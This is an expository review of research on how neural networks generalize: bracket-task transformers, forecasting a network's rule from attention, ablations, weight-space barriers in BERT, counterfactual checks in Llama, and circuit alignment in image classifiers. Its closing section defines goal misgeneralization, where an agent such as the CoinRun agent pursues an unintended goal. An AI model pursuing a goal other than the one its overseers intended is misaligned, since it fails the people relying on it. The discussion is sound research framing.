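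The second theorem concerns a Latin square chosen at random from all those of a given size. For any learner that sees only the observed cells, the probability of reaching any fixed accuracy above zero on the unseen cells approaches zero as the square grows. There are at least (q/e²)^(q²) Latin squares with q symbols, too many for a fixed fraction of the cells to identify one even approximately. Because the examples contain too little information to predict the unseen cells, a network's failure on such a table does not show that it preferred a shortcut.

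In one experiment, researchers shuffled the rows, columns and symbols of the addition table modulo 97 in ten random ways, then trained three networks on 30% of the cells of each shuffled table. All 30 runs generalized, with a median accuracy of 100% on the unseen cells. For comparison, the researchers used eight Latin squares built by a random procedure. All 24 of these runs fitted the training cells but scored below 0.14% on the rest, where guessing would give about 1%. Scores can fall below chance because any symbol that already appears in the same row or column must be wrong.

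Written as polynomials, the shuffled tables look as complicated as the random ones. Both have more than 9,100 of a possible 9,409 terms, while ordinary addition has two. But the network starts with an unrelated list of numbers for every symbol, so renaming the symbols doesn't change how hard the table is to learn. The length of a description depends on the language, and polynomials are the wrong language for predicting what the network will learn here. The random training seed accounted for about 93% of the variation in when the shuffled-table networks generalized, and the choice of table for only about 7%.

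Some tables fall between the extremes. In one type of table with 64 symbols, each answer combined a regular two-way part with an irregular 32-way part. Networks that saw about 30% of the cells got the two-way part right about 98% of the time, but almost never got the full answer right. The networks that tracked the parity of a shuffle and guessed the rest had similar partial success.

The theorems have several limits. They describe what happens as tables grow without bound, and the second says little about tables as small as those in the experiment. Its bound on the probability of success is informative only if

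q^(τ(1 − α)) > 2e² ≈ 14.8,

where α is the fraction of cells observed and τ is the accuracy required. With 97 symbols and 30% of the cells, it says nothing about accuracies below about 84%. To say anything about an accuracy of 50%, it would need about 2,200 symbols. The failures in the experiment were therefore much worse than the theorem required.

The first theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. It leaves out groups in which the order of combining elements matters, such as the rearrangements of five objects, although networks often learn those in practice. Gu and colleagues also did not show that their trained networks are minimum-norm solutions.

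The cells must also be a random sample of the whole table. In an earlier experiment that Gu and colleagues cite, researchers trained transformers on addition modulo 97 but withheld every pair in which both numbers were at or below a cut-off. Final accuracy was 99% with a cut-off of 30 and 57% with a cut-off of 60. The bracket task has a gap of this kind, so the theorem does not guarantee that small weights would lead a network to learn NESTED.

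## Can the internals of a small network predict its answers on unfamiliar inputs?

The training labels in the bracket task fit both EQUAL-COUNT, which only compares totals, and NESTED, which also checks the order of the brackets. The direct way to find out which rule a network follows is to test it on strings such as `))((`, where the two rules give different answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues asked whether researchers could predict the result from the network's attention on familiar strings.

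Predicting a network's answers from its internals would be most useful where nobody has the unfamiliar inputs yet. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that studying a network's internals could become a way of evaluating it, if researchers could trust the results.

### The 270 networks

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, 30 for each combination of depth (one, two or three layers) and weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.01). Within a combination, the networks differed in the number of attention heads, the initial weights and the order of the training data.

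Every network was trained on the same 200,000 strings five times. The strings had up to 40 brackets, and most had around 20. Half were properly nested, so both rules label them True. The other half were random strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, which both rules label False. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of these two kinds.

The unfamiliar test set contained only strings with equal counts and faulty nesting. NESTED labels these strings False and EQUAL-COUNT labels them True. A network's NESTED accuracy is the share of them it labels False, so a score of 0% means its answers match EQUAL-COUNT's on every string.

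| Result on the unfamiliar strings | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% NESTED accuracy | 61 | 0 | 5 |
| About 55%, judging by the first bracket | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 90% NESTED accuracy | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Anything else | 17 | 75 | 72 |

Most of the networks are in the last row, though many of them lean clearly towards one rule. Two-layer networks typically scored close to 90%, and only 2% of them scored below 20%. Three-layer networks varied the most. Only three of the 270 networks labelled every unfamiliar string False, so networks described as "following NESTED" nearly always do so only approximately.

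Depth and weight decay strongly affected which rule the networks learned. With any weight decay, one-layer networks always learned EQUAL-COUNT. With the stronger weight decay, all the two-layer networks learned NESTED. The number of heads made no significant difference. Changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data could shift NESTED accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, all of which scored above 60%.

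The networks that settled on NESTED often did so long after they had mastered the familiar strings. The delay resembles grokking, except that held-out accuracy is already near 100% and does not reflect the change.

### Judging by the first bracket

The 12 one-layer networks in the second row followed a third rule, FIRST-SYMBOL, on the unfamiliar strings. This rule gives True if the string starts with an opening bracket and False otherwise.

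| String | Opening minus closing brackets after each symbol | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | FIRST-SYMBOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | True |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False | False |

The string `())(` has equal counts and starts with an opening bracket, so only NESTED gives False. For `))((`, only EQUAL-COUNT gives True. It takes both strings to tell all three rules apart.

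The score of 55% follows from the make-up of the test set. Half of all strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets start with a closing bracket, and none of those is properly nested. For strings of 20 brackets, removing the properly nested ones raises the share that start with a closing bracket from half to exactly 55%. The score alone does not show that a network uses the first bracket, because deeper networks sometimes passed through 55% during training even though their individual answers did not follow it.

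These 12 networks cannot be using FIRST-SYMBOL on familiar strings, because it would get every True example right but only about half of the False ones, or about 75% overall. Li and colleagues infer that the networks have another procedure that works on familiar strings, and that FIRST-SYMBOL overrides it on unfamiliar ones. They suggest that FIRST-SYMBOL comes from a leftover circuit that helped early in training and then became unnecessary.

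Two findings support this. Most one-layer networks seem to go through a FIRST-SYMBOL phase, although there were only five saved copies of each network to check. All 12 networks that ended in this phase were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove circuits that a network no longer needs.

A simpler possible explanation is that the networks follow the rule "equal counts, and the first bracket is an opening one", which also fits every training label and gives the same answers as FIRST-SYMBOL on the unfamiliar test strings. A network following this rule would not need a leftover circuit to take over when the data change. The second condition makes no difference on familiar strings, because every familiar string with equal counts starts with an opening bracket. The networks' answers are consistent with both explanations, and Li and colleagues did not isolate the circuit to find out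 which is right.

### Heads that track depth

The running difference between opening and closing brackets is called the depth, and a negative depth breaks the nesting rule. Li and colleagues looked at how heads at the end marker distribute their attention over strings that contain both negative and non-negative depths. They call a head hierarchical if it shows one of two patterns on at least 80% of these strings:

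- A violation-detecting head favours brackets at negative depth.
- A sign-matching head favours brackets whose depth has the same sign as the depth at the last bracket. If the string ends at a negative depth, it favours negative depths, and otherwise it favours non-negative ones.

| String | Depths | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Third and fourth brackets | Third and fourth brackets |
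| `())(((` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Third bracket | All except the third |

Both strings have unequal counts, as did some of the strings in the networks' training data. A researcher can therefore look for hierarchical heads without using any strings on which EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED disagree.

### How good are the forecasts?

Two-layer and three-layer networks with a hierarchical head had higher NESTED accuracy than those without one. Depth and weight decay also influence which rule a network follows, so comparing networks that share both is more informative. In every such group with a wide spread of results, the median network without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of networks with one. Lacking a hierarchical head is weaker evidence of a network's rule than having one, because a network can also follow NESTED with nearly even attention.

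A revised version of the study tested the forecasts on networks that had played no part in fitting them. It compared three predictors:

- The presence of a hierarchical head on familiar strings.
- Fifteen numbers that summarize attention on 1,000 familiar strings without referring to depth. They include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. A standard machine-learning method, a random forest, learned to combine them.
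- The network's depth, number of heads and weight decay, with no look inside.

The researchers scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen NESTED network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They first fitted the predictors on 150 random networks and tested them on the other 120. Then they held out all 30 networks with one combination of depth and weight decay at a time. They could compute a score for only the six of nine combinations that contained both NESTED and other networks.

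| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Held-out combination |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention summary | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first test, forecasts based only on the training settings would have been better than forecasts based on attention. In the second, the settings were almost useless because all 30 networks in a held-out combination share the same depth and weight decay. Only the number of heads could separate them, and that has no significant effect on the rule. The second test therefore shows that attention can distinguish between networks that the settings cannot, which is what a researcher would want from it, but it does not show that the settings are unreliable in general.

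A score of 0.75 means the predictor puts one pair in four in the wrong order. Such a predictor is useful for deciding which networks to examine first, but it is far too inaccurate to certify any one of them.

### Removing what predicts the rule

A head may indicate which rule a network follows without helping to carry it out. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it and left the rest of the network unchanged. If hierarchical heads carry out NESTED, NESTED accuracy should fall.

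For this test, they sorted the heads by their attention on the unfamiliar strings. Both types were about equally good signs of NESTED, but the ablation lowered NESTED accuracy in networks with violation-detecting heads and raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. Ablating one head at a time or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern had weaker effects in the same directions.

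So a sign-matching head is evidence for a rule even though it hinders that rule. Similarly, an insulin pen in someone's bag is good evidence that the person is prone to high blood sugar, although insulin lowers blood sugar.

The definition of a sign-matching head suggests one reason for the effect. Every string in the unfamiliar test set has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it ends at depth zero, and a sign-matching head favours the brackets at non-negative depth. In `())(`, the head favours the first, second and fourth brackets, but only the third, at negative depth, shows that the string is faulty. Uniform attention would give the third bracket a larger share. Li and colleagues offer two more general conjectures, that the heads may be by-products of learning NESTED or that they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are leftovers, because networks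 trained with weight decay have them more often.

The reversal depends on how researchers sort the heads. When Li and colleagues sorted them by their attention on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower NESTED accuracy. The forecasts in the table use only familiar strings, so a researcher making one could not have identified in advance the heads that hinder the rule.

On familiar strings, the ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.5% on average. The drop in a network's accuracy on these strings was only weakly correlated with the change on unfamiliar strings (0.24). Someone who tested only familiar strings could easily have concluded that the attention patterns do not matter.

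Li and colleagues propose that the networks contain backup circuits, which make up for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that an ablation with no effect on familiar data is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. However, the result may not require backup circuits to explain it. Counting is enough to label every familiar string, and a network can count with even attention, so depth-tracking heads could be dispensable on those strings.

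### Two rules in one network

Other experiments give more direct evidence that a network can contain a circuit for a rule it does not follow. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on McCoy and colleagues' question-formation task, where the training questions fit both MOVE-MAIN (move the main clause's auxiliary) and MOVE-FIRST (move the first auxiliary).

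The researchers attached a gate to each of a network's 48 attention heads. They then froze the weights and trained only the gates, which had to shut off as many heads as possible while the remaining network did well on chosen examples. They applied this to a network that had trained for 15,000 steps and followed MOVE-MAIN on 30% of the discriminating questions:

- Gates trained on 100 discriminating questions left a smaller network that followed MOVE-MAIN every time.
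- Gates trained to do well on familiar questions and badly on those 100 left a network that never followed MOVE-MAIN on discriminating questions, but was still perfect on familiar ones.

Ahuja and colleagues repeated the search on copies of the network saved during training. They could first extract the MOVE-FIRST circuit after about 6,000 steps and the MOVE-MAIN circuit after about 9,000, when the full network followed MOVE-MAIN only 5% of the time. The network later followed MOVE-MAIN more often, but the MOVE-FIRST circuit remained.

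Two checks suggest that the search finds circuits already in the network rather than creating them by adjusting its 48 gates. The search failed on networks with random weights. It also failed to find a MOVE-FIRST circuit in networks whose training data included questions that only MOVE-MAIN answers correctly, even after the researchers tried 128 settings of the search. But the result may depend on having several heads per layer. In networks with one head per layer, the search usually found neither circuit, although these networks followed MOVE-MAIN more often than networks with four heads per layer did.

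If two rules compete inside a network, ablating a head could raise NESTED accuracy by weakening the rule competing with NESTED, even if the head has no direct connection with depth. Li and colleagues' ablations do not rule this out. Ahuja and colleagues' search could in principle test this explanation in the bracket networks, but it requires inputs on which the two rules give different answers, so it cannot replace a forecast from familiar data.

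### Seventy-nine networks that form questions

The revised study by Li and colleagues also includes 79 transformers trained to form questions. Each had six layers, eight heads per layer and about 19 million weights. They differed essentially only in their random seeds, so a forecast could not rely on differences in depth or weight decay. All 79 were perfect on familiar questions.

The researchers then looked for a head in the first three layers that attends from the marker indicating that a question is required to the main clause's auxiliary. A head counted if it gave the auxiliary more than 20% of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and those 59 followed MOVE-MAIN more often on average than the rest. Changing the two thresholds did not reverse the difference. On held-out networks, the presence of the head scored 0.76 on the same ranking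 measure, compared with 0.72 for the attention summary.

Most networks that followed MOVE-MAIN had such a head, but so did a fair number of the others. The bracket task showed the opposite pattern, in which many NESTED networks lack the head but its presence is a more reliable sign that a network is NESTED.

Removing these heads had almost no effect. On average, the probability of choosing the main clause's auxiliary on discriminating sentences rose by 0.2 percentage points with one kind of ablation and fell by 0.7 percentage points with the other. Neither change was statistically significant, and all 59 networks still answered all the familiar questions correctly. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, but don't claim they are common.

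In question formation, the correlation between this head and the rule is real, but nobody has explained it. The main clause's auxiliary is also the first one in every familiar question, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test. The correlation is easier to explain for the bracket heads because they respond to depth, which NESTED requires and EQUAL-COUNT does not.

### The case for forecasting without a mechanism

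*Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper on the bracket task, presented the forecasts as a challenge to the view that only causal intervention can explain a network's behaviour. The later study makes a more modest argument about prediction. It appeals to instrumentalism, the position in the philosophy of science that the purpose of a theory is to predict observations, whether or not the things it describes are real. On this view, a researcher can use a depth-tracking head as a sign of NESTED without knowing what the head does.

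Li and colleagues compare their method to twin studies in genetics, which estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes, so an intervention is sometimes less informative than a correlation across a population. Ablation has a similar problem, since it puts a network into a state that never occurred during training.

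The argument holds for the new networks on which the forecasts were right, but its weakness is how much information the forecasts required. The researchers looked for heads that track depth because they already knew that NESTED was a candidate. This objection applies less to the attention summary, which doesn't refer to depth and did slightly better on the bracket task. But the random forest still had to learn from 150 networks whose answers on the unfamiliar strings were known. Anyone who has those strings can run them through the new network and get its answers directly, which is faster and more reliable than a forecast.

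The method would save work if researchers could fit a predictor where they have discriminating inputs and then apply it where they do not, but none of these experiments tried that. For question formation, Li and colleagues defined a new kind of head and refitted the attention summary from scratch. Neither predictor applies to an LSTM without attention heads. A predictor fitted on one task also might not carry over to another, since removability predicted opposite outcomes for sorting and minimum-finding. The strongest reason for still wanting causal evidence is that a researcher who understood why a hierarchical head accompanies NESTED would have a better chance of knowing where the connection fails.

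Compute is another obstacle. Training hundreds of small transformers takes little of it, but training 150 copies of a large language model to calibrate a forecast is impractical. Li and colleagues add that random variation may matter less in larger models, and that individual attention heads may have less distinct roles.

Studying one network closely does not guarantee better forecasts, however. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to supply the closing brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. The second layer's attention seemed easy to interpret because it used nesting depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Interpreting a network often involves implicitly keeping the features that seem important and discarding the rest. The researchers did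 this explicitly by reducing the numbers that determine this layer's attention to as few as four dimensions, then compared the simplified network with the original.

On familiar bracket patterns, the original network and the simplified version gave the same answer almost every time. On patterns absent from training, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often differed from it. Relying on the simplified version would have meant predicting failures that did not happen. A different simplification, which restricted the attention head to its highest-scoring position, led to the opposite error. It matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate. An account of a mechanism can therefore pass every check on familiar data and still underestimate or overestimate the network's accuracy on unfamiliar data.

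Researchers can also test whether internal measurements capture something relevant by using them to change which rule networks learn. *Patterning* (2026) reports such an experiment on the bracket task. The experiment used susceptibility, a measurement of a network's internals, to select familiar strings that should count for more or less in training. EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED give the same label to all of these strings. Each version of the training data was used to train 100 new networks. With the original data, mean NESTED accuracy was 31%, and the distribution had the same two peaks that Li and colleagues had found. One reweighting led all 100 networks to EQUAL-COUNT, with a mean NESTED accuracy of 0.4%. The opposite reweighting raised the mean to 49.7%, so it made NESTED more common but left many networks with the shortcut. *Patterning* attributes the weaker effect to a shortage of the relevant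 strings in the original data.

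## Do such predictions work for language models and image classifiers?

The bracket and question-formation networks were small, and researchers trained each from scratch on a single task. Other studies have tried to predict how larger pretrained models will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Some predict which rule a model follows, others whether a particular answer is correct, and others which of several models will be most accurate.

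### Averaging the weights of two models

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of this kind. Its main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model can often get the right answer by checking whether the two sentences share most of their words, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer when the second sentence is "The dog was scared by the cat".

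The researchers analysed 100 copies of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on this task. All of them started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the seed. To compare models A and B, Juneja and colleagues mixed their weights:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured each mixture's loss on 512 familiar examples. If the loss rises between the two models, there is a barrier between them. Its height is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the straight line between the two models' losses. For example, if A has a loss of 0.40 and B has 0.44, the line's midpoint is 0.42, so a half-and-half mixture with a loss of 0.60 exceeds it by 0.18.

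This measure can miss a bump in the middle of a dip. Suppose the losses along the path are 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. None exceeds the loss at the ends, but the loss rises by 0.15 between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the path.

Sorting the models by this gap produced two groups. Barriers were low within each group and higher between them.

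| Accuracy | Larger group (88 models) | Smaller group (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sentence pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Pairs that share words without an implication | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The groups were almost equally accurate on familiar pairs, but even the best model in the smaller group scored only about 16% on the second test, where guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. Neither group had learned the intended mechanism, and the barrier separated models that used different shortcuts. Juneja and colleagues concluded that the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger group tended to assume that a sentence implies any clause or phrase inside it.

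Barriers in the loss on the training data also predicted the scores on the second test, so finding the groups requires no special data. Determining which rule each group follows still requires inputs that distinguish the rules, as it did for the forecasts from attention patterns. Once each group's rule is known, a new model's group could indicate which rule it follows.

The evidence was weaker for other tasks and for RoBERTa. On a duplicate-question task, the two groups differed more clearly in their scores on familiar data than on the discriminating test, so the barrier may have reflected the models' general quality. On a grammar task, one of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial barriers. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was pretrained for longer, formed no clear groups even on the sentence-pair task. This is a reason to doubt that the method would work on current language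 models, which have had far more pretraining than BERT or RoBERTa.

### Checking a price in two steps

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model's individual answers were correct. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with about 8 billion weights. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds, all of them numbers from 0 to 20. Earlier research had found that a language model solves this task with two internal checks:

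- P is true if the price is above the lower bound.
- Q is true if the price is below the upper bound.

The model answers yes if both are true. Huang and colleagues first located P and Q in the activations by searching for directions that, when copied from one run into another, changed the answer as this description predicts. They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. They found P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, both at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

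Their first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether a new answer depends on these checks in the usual way. Suppose we ask the model in a new prompt whether a $7.50 item costs between $5 and $9, and it answers yes.

1. Infer the checks from the answer. A yes implies that P and Q are both true.
2. Choose a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly and for which one check is false. For an item at $10 and bounds of $12 and $15, P is false, Q is true and the answer is no.
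3. Copy the directions for P from the new run into the familiar one. If the new run represents P as true in the usual form, the familiar answer should change to yes.
4. Repeat with other familiar prompts, and do the same for Q.

The score for each check is the share of k familiar prompts on which the answer after copying matches the prediction:

score = (number of matches) / k

A low score suggests that the model did not reach its new answer in the usual way, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

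The second method, value probing, takes less compute because it needs no copying once the researchers have located the checks. They train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the value of a check from its directions. On a new prompt, they predict an error if the classifier gives a low probability to its most likely value, which happens when the activations lie close to the boundary between true and false. But a linear classifier can give a high probability to a value even when the activations are unlike any in its training data, which may be one reason why value probing did less well.

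### Scores on altered prompts

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that ignore causal role. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of the tokens it writes. The other trains a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. They also trained a correctness probe on the directions they had located.

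The table shows results for the price task and for a task where the model reads a short story and names the person mentioned only once. The altered prompts used a different currency symbol or Chinese names. The score is the ranking measure used for the bracket forecasts, now applied to correct and wrong answers, so guessing again scores 0.5.

| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency | Names, familiar | Names, in Chinese |
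|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe, last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Probe, located directions | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.804 | 0.611 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

On familiar price prompts, the ordinary probe beat counterfactual simulation, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the currency changed. A correctness probe on the located directions did only slightly better. On this task, then, probing the located directions helped less than testing what the activations along them do.

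Across five tasks, each altered in two ways, counterfactual simulation had the best score in eight of the ten cases. Its average score was 13.84% higher than the earlier methods' score. It also kept scoring well as the prompts became harder. In one task, the model saw two examples and then had to name a city's country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and the best confidence measure and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. Confidence scored 0.739, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

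Some activations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer but did little to predict whether it was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

### What a researcher has to know first

Both methods need familiar prompts with known answers and a description of the mechanism, which Huang and colleagues took from earlier research. Unlike a correctness probe, these methods do not need examples of wrong answers, which is useful when a model rarely makes mistakes.

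The strongest version of counterfactual simulation also needs a way to recognise the answer in the model's output, such as a rule that finds "yes" or "no". A simpler version compares the first tokens of the output. This version scored 0.624 on prices in a new currency, no better than confidence.

A partial description of how the model works can be enough for such predictions, but their advantage over confidence may shrink. For a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to algebra, the researchers knew only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the answer. On the familiar format, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. When the researchers added a misleading fifth option, counterfactual simulation scored 0.810 and confidence scored 0.770.

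The method is also limited by how Huang and colleagues define out-of-distribution. They changed details such as currency symbols, spelling and language, but kept the mechanism that should solve the task the same. These changes can stop a good mechanism from working, but they are not designed to reveal a mechanism that was wrong from the start. If a model mistakenly represents P as false and answers accordingly, copying could still give the predicted results, and the method would rate a wrong answer as reliable.

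### Comparing circuits for dogs and horses

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) try to rank image classifiers by their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture. Their main dataset, PACS, has seven classes of object in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The Circuit Alignment Score is based on the idea that a robust classifier should use much the same circuit to recognise a dog in a photograph as in a cartoon, and a different circuit to recognise a horse.

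The researchers started from pretrained networks and kept their weights fixed. They added small trainable modules called adapters and looked for circuits among the adapters' units and, in vision transformers, the attention heads as well. They then took four steps:

1. For each class in each domain, disable one unit at a time and measure how the network's score for that class changes on images of that class. Keep the units with the largest effects, 30 per layer for PACS.
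2. Disable each of these units again and measure its effect on the selected units in the next layer. Draw a link wherever the effect is large enough. The result is a graph of units and weighted links.
3. Compare graphs from two domains by counting the small tree-shaped patterns they have in common. The comparison gives a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical graphs.
4. Combine the comparisons into one score.

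Let S_ij be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in the other. With c classes,

CAS = (1/c) Σ_i S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} S_ij

The first term is the average similarity between circuits for the same class, and the second is the average between circuits for different classes. Suppose the only classes are dog and horse. If the dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8 across the two domains, the horse circuits have 0.7, and the two comparisons between dog and horse circuits give 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The score falls if the dog circuit changes between domains or becomes more like the horse circuit.

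The circuit extracted depends partly on which images are used, so Banerjee and colleagues also extracted circuits repeatedly from different images in the same domain. These circuits had an average dissimilarity of 0.096, compared with 0.501 for circuits from different domains, so most of the difference between domains was not noise.

### Forty-eight classifiers

The researchers trained 48 classifiers, one for each combination of four network designs, four training methods and three regularization settings. Each classifier trained on three domains. The researchers averaged each classifier's score over pairs of those domains, then compared the ranking by average score with the ranking by accuracy on the fourth domain. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Office-Home and DomainNet are larger datasets, with 65 and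 345 classes.

| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

CKA was the best of three measures that compare activations without comparing circuits. The other two reached 0.23 and 0.14 on PACS. Ordinary held-out accuracy is a tougher comparison, since it beat CKA on every dataset and is much easier to obtain. The Circuit Alignment Score did better than held-out accuracy too, but by a smaller margin than it beat CKA.

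All the training runs used the same seed, so the 48 classifiers differed in design or training settings. In one test on the bracket networks, the settings alone predicted the rule better than attention did, but Banerjee and colleagues did not include a predictor based on settings alone. They report high correlations among classifiers with the same training method (0.89 to 0.96) or the same design (0.91 to 0.95), so the score does more than identify one good method or design. But the experiment does not show whether the score can distinguish two classifiers that differ only in their seeds, as the bracket forecasts had to do.

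### From a stable circuit to an accurate model

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking by score becomes more reliable as the number of domains grows. For two classifiers, let m be the average difference between their scores over all possible domains, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference. With M domains drawn independently at random, the probability of putting the two in the wrong order is at most

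σ² / (M × m²).

If σ equals m, three domains give a bound of one third. However, the theorem is about estimating the classifiers' average scores, not their accuracy. To connect the two, the researchers assume that a classifier with higher average accuracy across domains always has a higher average score. They prove a related result only for classifiers that are perfect in every domain. Under certain conditions, such a classifier must have circuits that are stable across domains and distinct between classes. They don't prove the converse, so a classifier with such circuits might not be accurate.

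For ordinary classifiers, the evidence for the assumption is the correlations in the table. Banerjee and colleagues accept that it holds only approximately and that most mistakes occur among classifiers of similar accuracy.

Computing the score takes data as well as the model's weights, although it is described as a prediction from weights alone. The adapters need training, and finding a circuit means running labelled images of each class through the network. These images must come from at least two domains. With one domain, the score can only compare that domain's circuits with themselves, and the rank correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. The method needs no images, labelled or unlabelled, from the new domain.

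*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes two other measures based on circuits in vision transformers, one for choosing a model before deployment and one for monitoring it afterwards. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison on PACS, the monitoring measure reached 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the Circuit Alignment Score on vision transformers. But Banerjee and colleagues list both *Inside-Out* measures as needing unlabelled images from the new domain, which may not exist when someone has to choose a model.

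### A rule, an answer or a ranking

Lee and colleagues distinguish detecting a faulty mechanism behind correct answers from predicting future failures. The two can differ greatly, as with a bracket network that follows EQUAL-COUNT perfectly and so gets `))((` wrong.

| What the method predicts | Likely result for this network |
|---|---|
| The rule it follows | EQUAL-COUNT, which implies the wrong answer on `))((` |
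| Whether its answer to `))((` is correct | "Correct", if the researcher has located the comparison of counts, because that comparison still determines the answer |
| Its rank among other networks | High, if the domains are short and long familiar strings, because the same circuit handles both |

Only a prediction of the rule would reveal the shortcut here. Counterfactual simulation detects when the usual mechanism stops working, and the Circuit Alignment Score detects when the mechanism changes between domains. A network can use a shortcut without either of these changes, because a shortcut that usually gives the right answer may work the same way on every input, including those where it gives the wrong one.

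The Circuit Alignment Score could still expose a shortcut that varies between the available domains. If a classifier recognised dogs by the grass around them in photographs and by their outlines in cartoons, the two circuits would probably differ. But if every training domain showed dogs on grass, the circuits could match and the classifier could score highly.

The copying step in counterfactual simulation could help predict which rule a network follows if researchers used it differently, although Huang and colleagues did not test this use. Of two familiar strings, `()))` has a prefix that breaks the nesting rule and `(())` does not. Copying only that information from the network's run on `()))` into its run on `(())` should change the answer to False if the network follows NESTED, but not if it only compares totals. The copied directions would have to exclude the totals, since unequal totals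 also make the answer False. The intervention would in effect combine equal totals with a faulty prefix, as in `))((`, without using any string on which the two rules disagree. Researchers would still need to have thought of NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT as candidates.

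## Are these cases goal misgeneralization?

A network that follows EQUAL-COUNT gets `))((` wrong and the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, even though every label and reward used to train them was correct. Whether these are the same kind of failure depends on which of at least three definitions of goal misgeneralization we use.

### Three definitions

Langosco and colleagues define it for reinforcement learning. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it gets low reward in a new environment but still acts as though it were pursuing some other reward. To make "as though" precise, they compare two ways of explaining the agent's path, τ. One supposes that the system is trying to maximize some reward R. The other supposes that it is a "device" carrying out a fixed policy d. Averaging over the candidates of each kind gives two probabilities:

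p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is how plausible each candidate is before anyone has seen the path. If p_agt is the larger of the two on average, the system is acting towards a goal, and low reward means it is the wrong goal.

They tried this on a small grid in which the target could be any square. One policy walked to the square where the target had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of about 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. Its probability was about 0.07, so the calculation classed it as a capability failure. The method is hard to use on larger problems because it needs a sensible η for every possible objective and the sums soon become intractable.

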